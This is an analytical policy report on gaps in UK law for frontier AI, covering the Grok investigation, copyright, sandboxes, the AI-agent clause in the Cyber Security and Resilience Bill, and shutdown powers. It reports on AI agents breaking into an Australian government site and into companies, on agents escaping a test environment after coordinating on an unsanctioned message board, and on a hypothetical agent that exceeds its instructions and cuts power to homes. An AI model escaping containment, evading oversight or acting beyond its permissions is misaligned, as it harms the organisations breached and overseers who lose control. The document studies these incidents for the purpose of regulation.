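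In January 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into X after widespread reports that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was producing sexualised fake images of real adults and children (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). People were making and sharing the images on X. Ofcom said it could not investigate how the separate Grok app created illegal images, because the Act does not cover every chatbot. The ICO can act wherever personal data is involved, and in February it opened investigations into both X and xAI.

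Ofcom (2026) published an update on its Grok investigation in mid-October, nine months after opening it. Such an investigation has to be careful because a fine could reach a tenth of a company's worldwide revenue and the company will probably appeal. But Anthropic released three versions of Mythos in the same nine months. A regulator that starts work after a model's release may still be gathering evidence about it after the developer has replaced it.

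Ministers have accepted that the Act left a gap for chatbots. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that it did not cover a chatbot that neither connected users with each other nor searched the live web. The government sought a power in the Crime and Policing Bill to bring such chatbots into scope. Narayan also said the government wanted the criminal law to deal directly with developers on one subject, a model's ability to create child sexual abuse material. This is a useful precedent because it shows that Parliament can write a rule about what a model is able to do when ministers think the harm is serious enough.

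When Ofcom finds a breach, it may struggle to enforce its decision abroad. Oliver Griffiths, who runs its online safety work, told a Lords committee that it was particularly hard to recover money from overseas sites with no assets in Britain. He added in *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026) that Ofcom can start seeking a court order against a site only while the breach continues, and cannot get one just because a company has not paid its fine.

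This matters less for Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, which have staff and customers in Britain and much to lose, than it would for a Chinese developer with no staff or customers there. Blocking a developer's website also does not remove copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Competition, consumer and financial rules

The CMA can impose some of the largest fines in the table, but for other kinds of wrongdoing. In its best-known case about a frontier developer, the CMA decided in March 2025, after more than a year, that Microsoft had not gained enough control over OpenAI for their partnership to count as a merger it could review. A different decision would not have changed how OpenAI tested its models.

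Competition law could hinder safety. If the leading developers agreed to delay a dangerous generation of models, a regulator might ask whether they had formed a cartel. The developers could argue that the benefits justified the agreement, but their lawyers would probably want an assurance from the regulator before they made it.

Consumer law is more promising because frontier companies make many public statements about safety. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to decide that a company has misled consumers, and fine it, without first going to court. A developer that advertised independent tests it had never commissioned would risk a fine. Developers can avoid that risk by making no safety claims, so the law may encourage them to say less about safety.

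If a bank uses a chatbot to advise customers or an AI model to refuse loans, the FCA can hold the bank and its senior managers responsible, and the bank will demand information from its supplier. The supplier itself normally has no obligations to the FCA. The financial regulators can set rules for its services and demand information from it only if the Treasury designates it as a critical third party, which the Treasury can do if the supplier's failure could threaten the financial system. The Treasury had not designated any companies when the Commons Treasury Committee reported on AI in January 2026. Designation would protect banks from a breakdown in the service, but it would not give the regulators control over the supplier's next model.

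### Product safety and negligence

Product safety law comes closest to what campaigners want, because it puts a duty on the maker before anyone gets hurt, but it was written mainly for physical goods. The maker of a toy with a chatbot inside must ensure that the toy is safe. It is doubtful that the same law covers a chatbot that people use through a website. There is similar doubt about whether software is covered by the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which lets an injured person claim compensation without proving carelessness. The Law Commission began a review of the Act in 2025.

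Medical software is an important exception. Its maker must meet safety requirements before sale, and for riskier devices an independent body must check the evidence. But whether these rules apply depends on the purpose the maker intends. A company that sells a general-purpose model and tells users not to rely on it for diagnosis is generally not selling a medical device, even if thousands of people ask the model about their symptoms every day.

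Negligence has no such limits and could apply to careless training, a badly contained experiment or a reckless release. Suppose an agent under test escaped onto the internet and disabled a hospital's computers. A patient injured as a result would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that its conduct fell below a reasonable standard, and that this caused the injury. The last two would be expensive to prove, because the evidence would be inside the company and experts disagree about what reasonable care means for a frontier model. The hospital's purely financial losses would be even harder to recover.

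The prospect of compensation claims may make developers more careful, and published safety frameworks could help a court decide what a careful company does. But compensation is weak protection against a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets and so has little reason to worry about the excess.

Contracts then move much of the ordinary risk away from developers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) found "far too much freedom" for powerful technology companies to pass liability to the businesses that use their systems, which are often smaller and know less about the model. The government had illustrated the same problem two and a half years earlier, in its 2024 example of an accountancy firm.

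### No regulator can hold back a release

At the February hearing, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, compared AI with medicines and asked the witnesses whether any of them could approve or reject a new AI product. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, said her organisation could not. Malcolm said that organisations must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of personal data, but "we have no veto as such".

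Chakrabarti made much the same point to Narayan three weeks later. He cited the conditions in the 2025 data Act that an organisation must meet before using a system to make automated decisions about people. In other areas, he said, regulators mostly check compliance after release. He argued that AI was more like the internet than a medicine, and that testing by AISI made up for the lack of prior approval.

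This argument has some merit, because a regulator that had to approve every AI product would spend most of its time on harmless ones. But the comparison works better for AI in general than for the few models at the frontier, and Narayan's answer relied on AISI to do the pre-release work that no regulator could. In February he told the committee that AISI's access to unreleased models was unparalleled and that he saw no reason to put it on a statutory footing. Seven months later Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI.

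Money also constrains regulators. Breeze said Ofcom employed around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. Stephenson said her commission's budget had stood at £17.1 million since 2012, which she called a cut of 35% over the past decade. The commission can demand the data behind a system that appears to discriminate, so it lacks staff more than it lacks powers. More money would improve the enforcement of equality law but would not give anyone the power to stop the release of a frontier model.

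### The claim that copyright already bans frontier models

Narayan said at the Labour conference that copyright makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the UK. If he was right, the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 is the country's strictest AI law. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes him as referring to models built on the transformer, the design behind today's leading chatbots.

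To train a model, a developer copies enormous numbers of books, articles and web pages. Anyone who copies a substantial part of a protected work in the UK needs the owner's permission unless an exception applies, and the exception for computer analysis covers only non-commercial research. A company that did this copying in the UK without licences would probably infringe copyright on a vast scale.

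John Buyers, the CMS lawyer who disputed the claim, thought Narayan was describing how difficult and expensive it would be to obtain the rights, which is different from a ban. Infringement is mainly a civil matter, so owners can choose not to sue, or can settle for a fee. A court might order a company to stop using certain works, which could ruin a training run, but a developer with licences could carry on, however dangerous the model. The UK government's *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence* explains that copyright protects the way an author expresses something, not the facts in it. Copyright is therefore of little use for keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model.

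Narayan has a better case if he meant that copyright keeps frontier training out of Britain in practice. *Permission to learn*, published by Onward, a think tank that regards this as a problem, argues that legal uncertainty drives developers to countries with looser rules. It notes that none of the most prominent language models are trained in Britain, and that even Stability AI, a London company, said it did all its training elsewhere. Energy prices and the location of data centres must also play a part. People in Britain can still use models trained abroad.

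In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty dropped its copyright claim about training because it lacked evidence that any took place in Britain. It still argued that Stability had brought an infringing copy into the country by making the finished model available here. The High Court rejected that argument in November 2025 because the model's weights did not contain or store copies of Getty's pictures. Getty won only a limited trade mark claim, over early versions of the model that reproduced its watermark.

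Only Getty's second argument had consequences for frontier developers. If the court had accepted it, copyright owners might have been able to challenge a foreign model when it went on sale in Britain, wherever the company had trained it. The judge rejected the argument, so a company can train a model abroad on material it could not lawfully have copied in Britain and offer it to British customers without the model's weights counting as an infringing copy. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

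### The Regulating for Growth Bill

The government's main plan for changing how existing rules apply to AI would relax them. Through the Regulating for Growth Bill, ministers want powers to suspend or modify legislation for approved companies in a regulatory sandbox, which is a supervised, time-limited trial. The AI Growth Lab, announced in 2025, would be one such sandbox, involving several regulators.

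The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026) sets out how a sandbox would work. First, someone identifies a law that hinders a new product, and the government legislates to create a sandbox. Companies apply, agree the scope and safeguards with the authorities, and test the product on real customers. Officials monitor the trial and can pause or stop it. If the evidence shows that the product is safe and effective, ministers can ask Parliament to make the legal change permanent.

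When the government published this guidance on 8 July 2026, it told businesses only that it "will seek" the powers in the bill. The ICO has run a sandbox for five years, but the sandbox mainly helps companies comply with existing data protection law.

Trials like these could produce better evidence than a consultation, because a regulator that watches an AI tool in a few clinics for six months will learn things that written submissions could not tell it. But officials under pressure to show growth may be too quick to call a trial successful. In March 2026 Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked whether safety obligations would be among the rules that a sandbox could never relax. Baroness Lloyd replied that there would be safeguards, according to Hansard (2026). A month earlier, Narayan had told the human rights committee that the red lines he had most in mind were human rights, workers'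 rights and intellectual property. If intellectual property stays on that list, developers could not use a sandbox to avoid copyright rules when training AI.

The bill would change little for frontier developers, because a sandbox can lift only existing rules, and hardly any of those restrict how a company trains a powerful model or when it releases one. The bill would affect regulators more. Pinsent Masons reported that it would strengthen their duty to consider economic growth, though without undermining core objectives such as safety. This stronger duty would give officials another reason to hesitate before opening a long investigation into a large AI investor.

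### "We should not assume"

By the autumn the government had stopped claiming that existing law would be enough indefinitely. On 16 September, Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying of AI's growing capabilities, "We should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient." In a report published the same week, the human rights committee called the law on AI "patchy and confused".

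The spokesperson added that any new measures would be based on evidence and aimed at identified risks, but the gaps in the regulation of training, internal use and release already existed. MPs had asked in 2023 for an analysis of where the law on AI fell short. In February 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether anyone had completed it. He pointed to the government's work on online safety and said he had not seen a single study of the gaps across AI as a whole.

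## The AI-agent powers in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

In October 2026 the government added a clause on AI agents to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the closest it has come to legislating on frontier AI. The clause would let ministers make rules for cases in which the systems of an essential service, such as energy, water or health, have been compromised, possibly because people lost oversight or control of an agent. It would bring loss of control, until then mainly a subject for AISI's researchers, into British law, but it does not require anyone to test a model before release.

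### Agents that broke into real systems

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent was researching public spending on medicines as part of an internal OpenAI test, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026).

OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach a month after discovering it, in an email to a general public inbox (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). TechSpot counts three months from the breach to its disclosure, so OpenAI may not have noticed for weeks. In late September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese expressed "extreme concern" and told reporters that the agent had "infiltrated" a public health website (ABC News, *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister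 says*, 2026).

Accounts differ on what the agent accessed. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*, wrote that it had accessed health care records in what was apparently the first incident of its kind. Fischer and Presta describe the site as a statistics portal, which would normally hold totals rather than patients' files. They add that most of the reported attacks by rogue agents exposed no personal data.

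Reports that September also described attacks by American companies' agents on government systems in the United States and Canada. Agents also attacked private companies. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and Google told the public almost two months later, after the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI handled its case better than Google did, publishing a technical report and letting METR investigate.

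OpenAI later apologised to Australia and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Companies have reason to wait, because first accounts of a breach are often wrong, but a government with an intruder in its systems needs a warning more urgently than a full explanation. Cyber security law commonly deals with this by requiring a short early notice and a fuller report later, and the British bill takes that approach for essential services.

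### The measures of 12 October

Narayan announced the government's response in his written statement of 12 October. The most developed part of it concerned the government's own computers. Officials had used frontier AI in two pilots to find and deal with 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of code across 18 departments, and Narayan said the programme would be extended urgently. The total does not show how many of the flaws were serious. Repairs like these protect a department from any attacker, whether a criminal or an escaped agent, and do not need an AI company's cooperation.

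The other measures were at an earlier stage. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), AISI and the culture department were working out how the government should respond when agents cause serious harm. The Cabinet Office said such an incident could develop faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments normally plan for. Ministers also promised to support work on verifying companies' claims about their systems, but left the details for later.

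Narayan gave only examples of what the government was considering for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill: ways to identify and report near misses, reduce AI risks that run across several organisations, and investigate AI incidents so that others could learn from them. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, called this part of the package "tweaks to legislation".

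In his speech the same day, Narayan compared the moment to 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. He concluded that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws. The comparison supports his policy less than he suggested, because the first four inspectors could enter a mill without its owner's agreement, while AISI's specialists have no such right at an AI company.

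### How the clause went through the Lords

The bill, which updates 2018 regulations on the security of the computer systems behind essential services, was already near the end of its passage. According to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, ministers introduced it on 12 November 2025 and the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026. The Lords debated it in committee on 1 and 3 September.

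The government tabled the AI clause on 19 October, a week after Narayan's statement. The Lords agreed to it at report stage on 26 October and gave the bill its third reading on 2 November. The bill then had to return to the Commons because the Lords had amended it. It is not clear whether MPs had accepted the clause by early December, or whether the bill had received royal assent. Either way, little changes for AI companies yet, because the clause only allows ministers to make regulations, and they must first consult and obtain Parliament's approval.

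In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an article on the website UnHerd, Smith (2026) complained that ministers had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments. She expected the debate on 26 October to be the only real chance for either House to scrutinise it. She was right that the timing was poor. MPs had finished their detailed work four months before the clause existed, and their debates on Lords amendments are usually short. But the Commons can still reject a Lords amendment, and Parliament would have another vote on the regulations.

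Peers had already objected to how much the bill left to ministers. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tabled an amendment to stop ministers using regulations to change the scrutiny requirements for a code of practice (UK Parliament, *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*, 2026). The amendment followed a recommendation by the Lords committee that examines delegated powers, which had reported on the bill in July, too early to consider the AI clause. That clause leaves even more for ministers to decide.

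### What ministers could do with the power

The powers apply when a compromise may be due to a loss of oversight or control of an AI agent. The word "may" matters because it is often hard to tell in the first hours whether an agent acted by itself, followed a badly written instruction or obeyed an intruder. If the powers applied only after someone had proved the cause, a company could delay until it had finished its own inquiry, as OpenAI did in Australia.

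The clause leaves its definitions to regulations, so ministers would have to decide what counts as an AI agent. This is difficult because ordinary office software increasingly takes actions without the user's approval. They would also have to decide how much control people must lose before an incident is reportable, so that regulators don't receive reports of minor errors, such as an agent going beyond its instructions by booking the wrong engineer.

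These choices have mattered in America and Europe. Fischer and Presta found that no agent breakout so far had clearly met the definition of a critical safety incident in California's law, or the nearly identical definitions in the New York and Illinois laws that take effect in 2027. The European Union's AI Office opened an investigation after it judged OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident insufficient, but it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident at all. British ministers could repeat the mistake if their regulations cover only disasters, even though the incidents of 2026 were useful mainly as warnings.

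Near-miss reporting would avoid that. Ben Spencer, the Conservative technology spokesman, proposed a version of it in the Commons committee on 5 February. Under his amendment, a company assessing an incident would have considered whether an autonomous system had failed in a way new to its industry, even if staff had prevented the harm, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026). Eight months later, Narayan included near misses in his list. Aviation has relied on near-miss reports for decades, but crews report more freely when they do not expect punishment, so regulations backed by fines would have to allow for that.

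Regulations under the clause could also provide for inspections, tests and penalties. According to the summary of the government's announcement in Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, their purpose is to understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. The government would therefore mostly use them after an incident. Under the same announcement, officials could share information abroad only with the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States, Canada and Australia. This would allow them to pass a warning to the governments affected in 2026.

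### Could a foreign developer be a "critical supplier"?

The government's factsheet says the clause does not create a general framework for AI. Smith, however, wrote that it would give Britain powers over AI companies anywhere in the world, including broad discretion to inspect them and make them test their models. In her example, the developer of an AI model used by an energy company or data centre becomes a "critical supplier" under the bill.

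The critical supplier provisions are older than the AI clause. They exist because an attacker can disable a hospital by disabling a company it depends on, such as the laboratory that analyses its blood samples. In the bill as introduced, a regulator may designate a supplier only if several conditions hold:

- The supplier provides goods or services directly to a regulated organisation.
- It relies on computer systems to do so.
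- An incident affecting those systems could disrupt the essential service.
- The disruption would probably have a significant impact on the economy or on daily life.

An American developer could meet all of these conditions. If a power company used the developer's model to run its control room and could not operate without it, a failure of the developer's servers might cut off electricity. The developer's size and nationality would not exempt it. Smith is therefore right that a foreign developer could be a critical supplier, but the bill already allowed for this before October.

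These provisions do not amount to power over AI companies in general, contrary to her suggestion. A developer becomes a critical supplier only if a regulator designates it, not merely because a customer in an essential service uses its model. Most uses of a chatbot in an energy company's offices would fall well short of the significant impact test. The provisions are also poorly suited to rogue agents because they concern incidents in the supplier's own systems, and a model can misbehave in a customer's control room while the developer's servers work properly.

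The word "directly" excludes more cases. Many companies get a model from a cloud provider or software firm, which is then the direct supplier instead of the developer. Peers tabled an amendment (15A in UK Parliament's published list) to extend the provisions beyond immediate contractual suppliers, which would have been unnecessary if the provisions already went further. Smith's claim that the developer of an open-weight model could be covered is weaker still. A developer that puts a model on the internet may not know who has downloaded it, and it is hard to call that a direct supply to an energy company.

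Designation might not require much of a developer either. PauseAI UK (2026) pointed out in written evidence that the bill let regulators designate critical suppliers but did not set matching baseline duties. Those duties would come in regulations, as would many of the bill's other main reforms, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026), Narayan had also presented the provisions as a way to include small companies that the bill's size limits would otherwise leave out, a description that does not fit OpenAI or Google.

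The 2018 regulations may offer another route, since they already cover some "relevant digital services", including cloud computing. Beeban Kidron tabled an amendment to find out whether the term includes AI models and agents, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). A developer that sells access to a model over the internet somewhat resembles a cloud company. If it counted as one, it would have to secure its service and report serious incidents to the ICO even without being designated, but it still would not need approval to release a model.

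The government's description is therefore more accurate. Everything in the clause depends on a compromise of systems that the bill protects, and a developer that supplies no essential service could train and release a dangerous model without being covered. However, a future government could use the clause extensively by making regulations that define an agent broadly and put heavy duties on designated developers. Smith's worry about wide powers with little scrutiny is reasonable, although she overstates how widely they would apply.

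### Proposals for an emergency shutdown

Some MPs and peers wanted a power to stop an AI system during an emergency. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled a new clause for the Commons report stage in June that would have let ministers take "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that a data centre used or deployed. The bill went to the Lords without the clause. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI, published the text as *Alex Sobel's amendment*.

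In September peers took up the idea of an "AI kill switch", as Kelly reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026). Peers withdrew or lost their proposals, and the government's own clause in October contained no shutdown power. A withdrawal in the Lords committee is little indication of how much support a proposal had, because the committee sat as a Grand Committee, where one objection blocks an amendment. Peers therefore normally withdraw anything the government opposes and decide later whether to force a vote.

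Speed is the main reason to want such a power. The government expects an incident involving AI agents to spread unusually fast, and ministers could lose valuable hours if they first had to find a legal basis for acting or wait for a court. An order from a minister would also protect a data centre operator from customers who sued over the interruption.

Sobel's version had practical weaknesses. Britain could order the shutdown only of data centres on its own territory, and most of the models that worry ministers run at least partly abroad. A large data centre also serves many customers, so closing it to stop one company's agent could cut off a hospital's access to its records. The definition of an AI system, a machine that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content or recommendations, would have covered a spam filter. The limits on the power would have depended almost entirely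 on how ministers defined an emergency.

The bill contains some emergency powers that let ministers give directions to regulated organisations when national security is at risk. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in August the government proposed adding to the bill's protections for essential services, including a possible ban on buying from risky vendors. Directing a power company to disconnect its AI agent would often do more good than closing a data centre, and would harm fewer people. But it would not stop an agent that had copied itself to computers outside any regulated company.

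For now, the ability to stop an agent rests mainly with the organisation that uses it. Turner reported that the NCSC published interim advice in August that organisations should be able to halt an agent's activity quickly, limit what it can access and monitor what it does. The advice is not binding. A power to halt frontier models themselves would belong in a wider frontier AI law.

### An example: an agent in an electricity network

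Suppose a company that runs the local electricity network for two million homes uses an AI agent, built on an American developer's model, to plan repairs. Although nobody has attacked the company, the agent goes beyond its instructions, changes settings in the control system and cuts off 40,000 homes for three hours.

| Question | The electricity company | The American developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report? | It must tell its regulator. The 2018 regulations allow 72 hours. The bill requires a first notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72. | No duty, unless a regulator has designated it and regulations require a report, or its own service counts as a regulated digital service |
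| Who must preserve evidence? | An inspector can already order it not to alter or destroy relevant material. Regulations under the clause could make preservation automatic. | Only what its contract with the company requires, with the same exceptions |
| Who must admit inspectors? | It must give them access to its premises, and may have to pay for the inspection. | No duty, with the same exceptions |
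| Who pays? | It risks a fine if its security was inadequate: up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover under the bill as introduced, whichever is higher. | Nothing to the regulator, with the same exceptions. The company could try to recover its losses under the contract. |

The duty to report does not depend on the AI clause, because cyber rules cover serious incidents whatever caused them. The clause would matter more after the report, when inspectors could test the agent to see whether it would do the same thing again and the regulator could warn other networks that use it. If an engineer had noticed the changed settings before any home lost power, the company might have nothing to report under the ordinary rules, but regulations on near misses could still require a report.

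To justify a fine after the outage, the regulator would have to show that the company had failed to take appropriate and proportionate precautions, for example by letting a repair-planning agent change live settings or by having no quick way to stop it. The NCSC's advice would not bind the company, but ignoring it would make the company's defence harder.

The company would struggle to explain why the agent acted as it did. It has its own instructions and logs, but some of the best evidence may be on the developer's servers, possibly for only a few weeks, and the developer alone knows how it trained the model. If the developer refuses to help, inspectors can press only the electricity company. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) found that the remaining gaps in liability for agents were most important for model developers. The company's contract probably limits what it can recover,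 and a negligence claim would be hard to prove, as it would be against any developer.

The result is defensible when the fault lies in how the company used the agent, since the company chose what access to give it. It makes less sense if the developer knew that the model tended to exceed its instructions and did not tell customers. Regulations could require developers to pass on such warnings, which would be a small burden, but the requirement would apply only to developers that a regulator has designated.

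The Australian incident shows a bigger gap, because the agent belonged to the developer and nobody in Australia had chosen to use it. If an agent from a test in California broke into a British hospital, the hospital would have to report the incident once it noticed. The developer might know weeks earlier but would have no duty under the clause to tell anyone unless it was already a designated supplier. If the agent broke into a government department's statistics website, as in Australia, the victim might not report it either, because the bill as introduced did not regulate central government departments. Ministers would then depend on the developer to contact them, and to use a more suitable channel than a public inbox.

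## What a frontier AI law would require: the proposals compared

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, contains the fullest official list of what British law lacks. The committee had started its inquiry only five weeks earlier. According to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), it first heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who had left over safety concerns, then questioned four leading developers, AISI and senior officials.

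The table groups the committee's ten gaps by subject and adds, for each gap, a question that Parliament or ministers would have to answer to fill it.

| Subject | What the committee found missing | What the law would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Access and testing | Powers to access models; independent verification of safety claims; enough control over training, containment and use inside the company | Which version testers receive, how early and for how long |
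| Proof of safety | Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds; evidence of safety before release | How much evidence is enough |
| Incident reporting | A duty to report | Whether near misses count |
| Power to stop | Powers to restrict or halt deployment | How serious a danger must be |
| Open-weight release | Enough safeguards for a release that nobody can undo | Whether these models need stronger evidence than others |
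| Liability | Adequate routes to compensation | Which company in the supply chain pays |
| Whistleblowers | Enough protection | Which staff the law protects, and whom they can tell |

### Access, testing and proof of safety

A law requiring developers to give AISI access to their models would have to specify the type of access and set a notice period. Otherwise, a company could comply by giving AISI an ordinary customer account the evening before launch. OpenAI has provided versions of its models that do not refuse harmful requests, and the law would have to say whether every developer must do the same. Parliament would probably leave such details to secondary legislation because testing methods change quickly, so ministers could make the Act demanding or almost worthless.

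Access to a model also does not show whether its developer followed its own safety procedures. To verify that, an outsider needs internal test results and the chance to question staff. A verifier without legal powers can expect refusals. As a small example, Anthropic refused in December to show Liam Byrne's committee the full METR review, even in confidence.

The gap on internal use is the hardest for Britain to fill. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) reports that the escape OpenAI disclosed on 21 July involved two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that it had not released. A law that applied only from the day of sale would not have covered the unreleased model.

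British inspectors cannot enter a laboratory in California at will, but Parliament could require a company that sells a model in Britain to show how it contained that model during training. The evidence would arrive too late to prevent an escape, although a company might take more care if it knew it would have to produce it.

On proof of safety, the committee wrote that government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. Under the Seoul commitments, each developer chooses its own thresholds. Ministers would instead have to specify, for example, how much help a model may give an amateur who is trying to make a dangerous virus. They would find it uncomfortable to announce an acceptable chance of mass deaths, but if the law required only that risks be "acceptable", companies would go on deciding what the word meant.

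The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) examined an OpenAI blueprint for an American federal law. The blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, relied on scientific methods that did not yet exist. The institute therefore thought the blueprint was really a sequence of steps, although OpenAI had presented it as a list of obligations.

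The same objection applies to any British law that requires proof of safety, and it is why AISI does not certify models. A regulator that insisted on real proof would have to block every frontier model, so in practice it would probably start to accept weak proof. A more realistic law would make developers submit their evidence and state what their tests could not establish, and would let a regulator attach conditions to the release.

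### Incident reporting and the power to stop

The July escape also prompted Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, to write to Kanishka Narayan on 4 September. OpenAI's agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board before they hacked Hugging Face. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

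The scope of a reporting duty depends heavily on how the law defines an incident. The EU's AI Act, for example, counts an incident as serious if it leads to outcomes such as a death, serious harm to health, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with a specific purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models.

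An agent that escapes from a test and reads another company's files may cause none of these outcomes. A British law could instead list reportable events, such as an escape from a test environment or the theft of a model's weights.

Reports and tests are of limited use if nobody can act on them. In the Lords exchange *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*, a peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch. Some of these methods could have let a user extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, but Anthropic released the models anyway. The peer wanted AISI to have a statutory power to delay or prevent a launch. The minister replied that AISI had tested both models before launch.

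Access was not the problem in that case. Nor does the case show that Anthropic was wrong to release the models, because AISI had also found a general way past the safeguards of every other system in its 2025 trends report. A regulator required to stop every model with a known weakness would have to stop all of them. It would need a narrower test, perhaps whether the model gives criminals significantly more help than they can already get elsewhere. It would also need milder options than a ban, such as limiting a model to vetted customers while the developer fixes it.

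The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, treats the power to stop as a matter of emergency planning. According to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*, the centre wrote that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". Its proposed preparedness framework, modelled on British plans for biological threats, would start by giving the government access to information about dangers from frontier AI. This would help with a fast-moving incident but would not settle whether a company can launch a model when the evidence against it is mixed.

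### Open weights, liability and whistleblowers

A power to stop a model works best when the developer runs the model on its own servers and can switch it off. With an open-weight model, the decision to stop it has to come before release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was particularly concerned about Chinese developers, whose open-weight models are easy to adopt and hard to control after release. Parliament could require stronger evidence for these models, but it could punish a company that ignored the rule only if the company had staff or assets in Britain. Otherwise, the law could still stop British businesses from offering the model to customers, but it could not stop a determined person from downloading it.

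The committee's finding on liability matches that of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which wrote in September that those best able to prevent harm should be responsible for preventing it. The developer is usually best able to prevent harm from a flaw that originated in training. A law could forbid developers to pass liability for such harm to their customers by contract. It could also make developers pay damages without proof of carelessness, so victims would not have to reconstruct what happened inside the company.

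Employment law already protects workers who report a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to health and safety. A researcher in London who thinks a model could help someone make a weapon might be able to rely on the last category. But skipping a safety test is not itself a breach of any legal obligation in Britain, so a new duty on developers would also widen the protection for their staff. Most frontier researchers work abroad and would need protection under the law of the country where they work.

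### Five approaches and the choice of regulator

The committee thought that no single kind of law would be enough, and that five might be needed together:

- targeted legislation on known risks;
- a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm;
- a framework of digital rights, with protections and remedies;
- criminal penalties for people who misuse models to cause harm;
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety.

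Only the targeted laws and the statutory duty would reliably bind a developer before anyone was hurt. Targeted laws are clearer, but only a general duty can cover dangers that Parliament has not foreseen. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, for example, requires employers to protect people as far as is reasonably practicable, and inspectors and courts decide what that means in a particular workplace. They can draw on decades of experience with machines and chemicals, but a court would have very little to guide it in deciding what was reasonably practicable for a frontier developer in 2026.

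The other approaches would fill different gaps. Digital rights could help someone challenge an automated decision. A criminal law on misuse might deter a fraudster, though not an agent that acts on its own. A convention could bind developers that British law cannot easily reach, but governments would take years to negotiate and ratify it. The committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency in 2027 to secure a convention.

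The committee stressed that AISI is not a regulator. It attributed AISI's success to voluntary cooperation from companies and access to talented staff, and wanted to protect both. It also thought that ministers accountable to Parliament should decide which risks are acceptable. Together, these views make a reasonable case for giving enforcement to a different body. Companies may tell AISI less if the same staff can fine them. AISI also helps developers repair their safeguards, so it would be awkward for it to judge whether those repairs were good enough.

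*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described AISI as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grew louder. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, found in July that AISI was disconnected from regulatory action, leaving a gap between identifying risks and preventing them. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a dedicated regulator. Other proposals would make AISI the regulator, including those from the peer in the Lords exchange and the LabourList article that called for a ban on pursuing superintelligence.

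Separating the regulator from AISI would protect companies' cooperation with AISI less than it first appears. If AISI had to pass every serious finding to the regulator, a company would have almost as much reason to be guarded with AISI as with the regulator, but if AISI could keep findings to itself, the gap that the Ada Lovelace Institute described would remain. A second body would also compete for the same scarce experts unless it could commission tests from AISI. A separate regulator still seems better on balance, mainly because the people who study a model would not also have to defend in court a decision to ban it.

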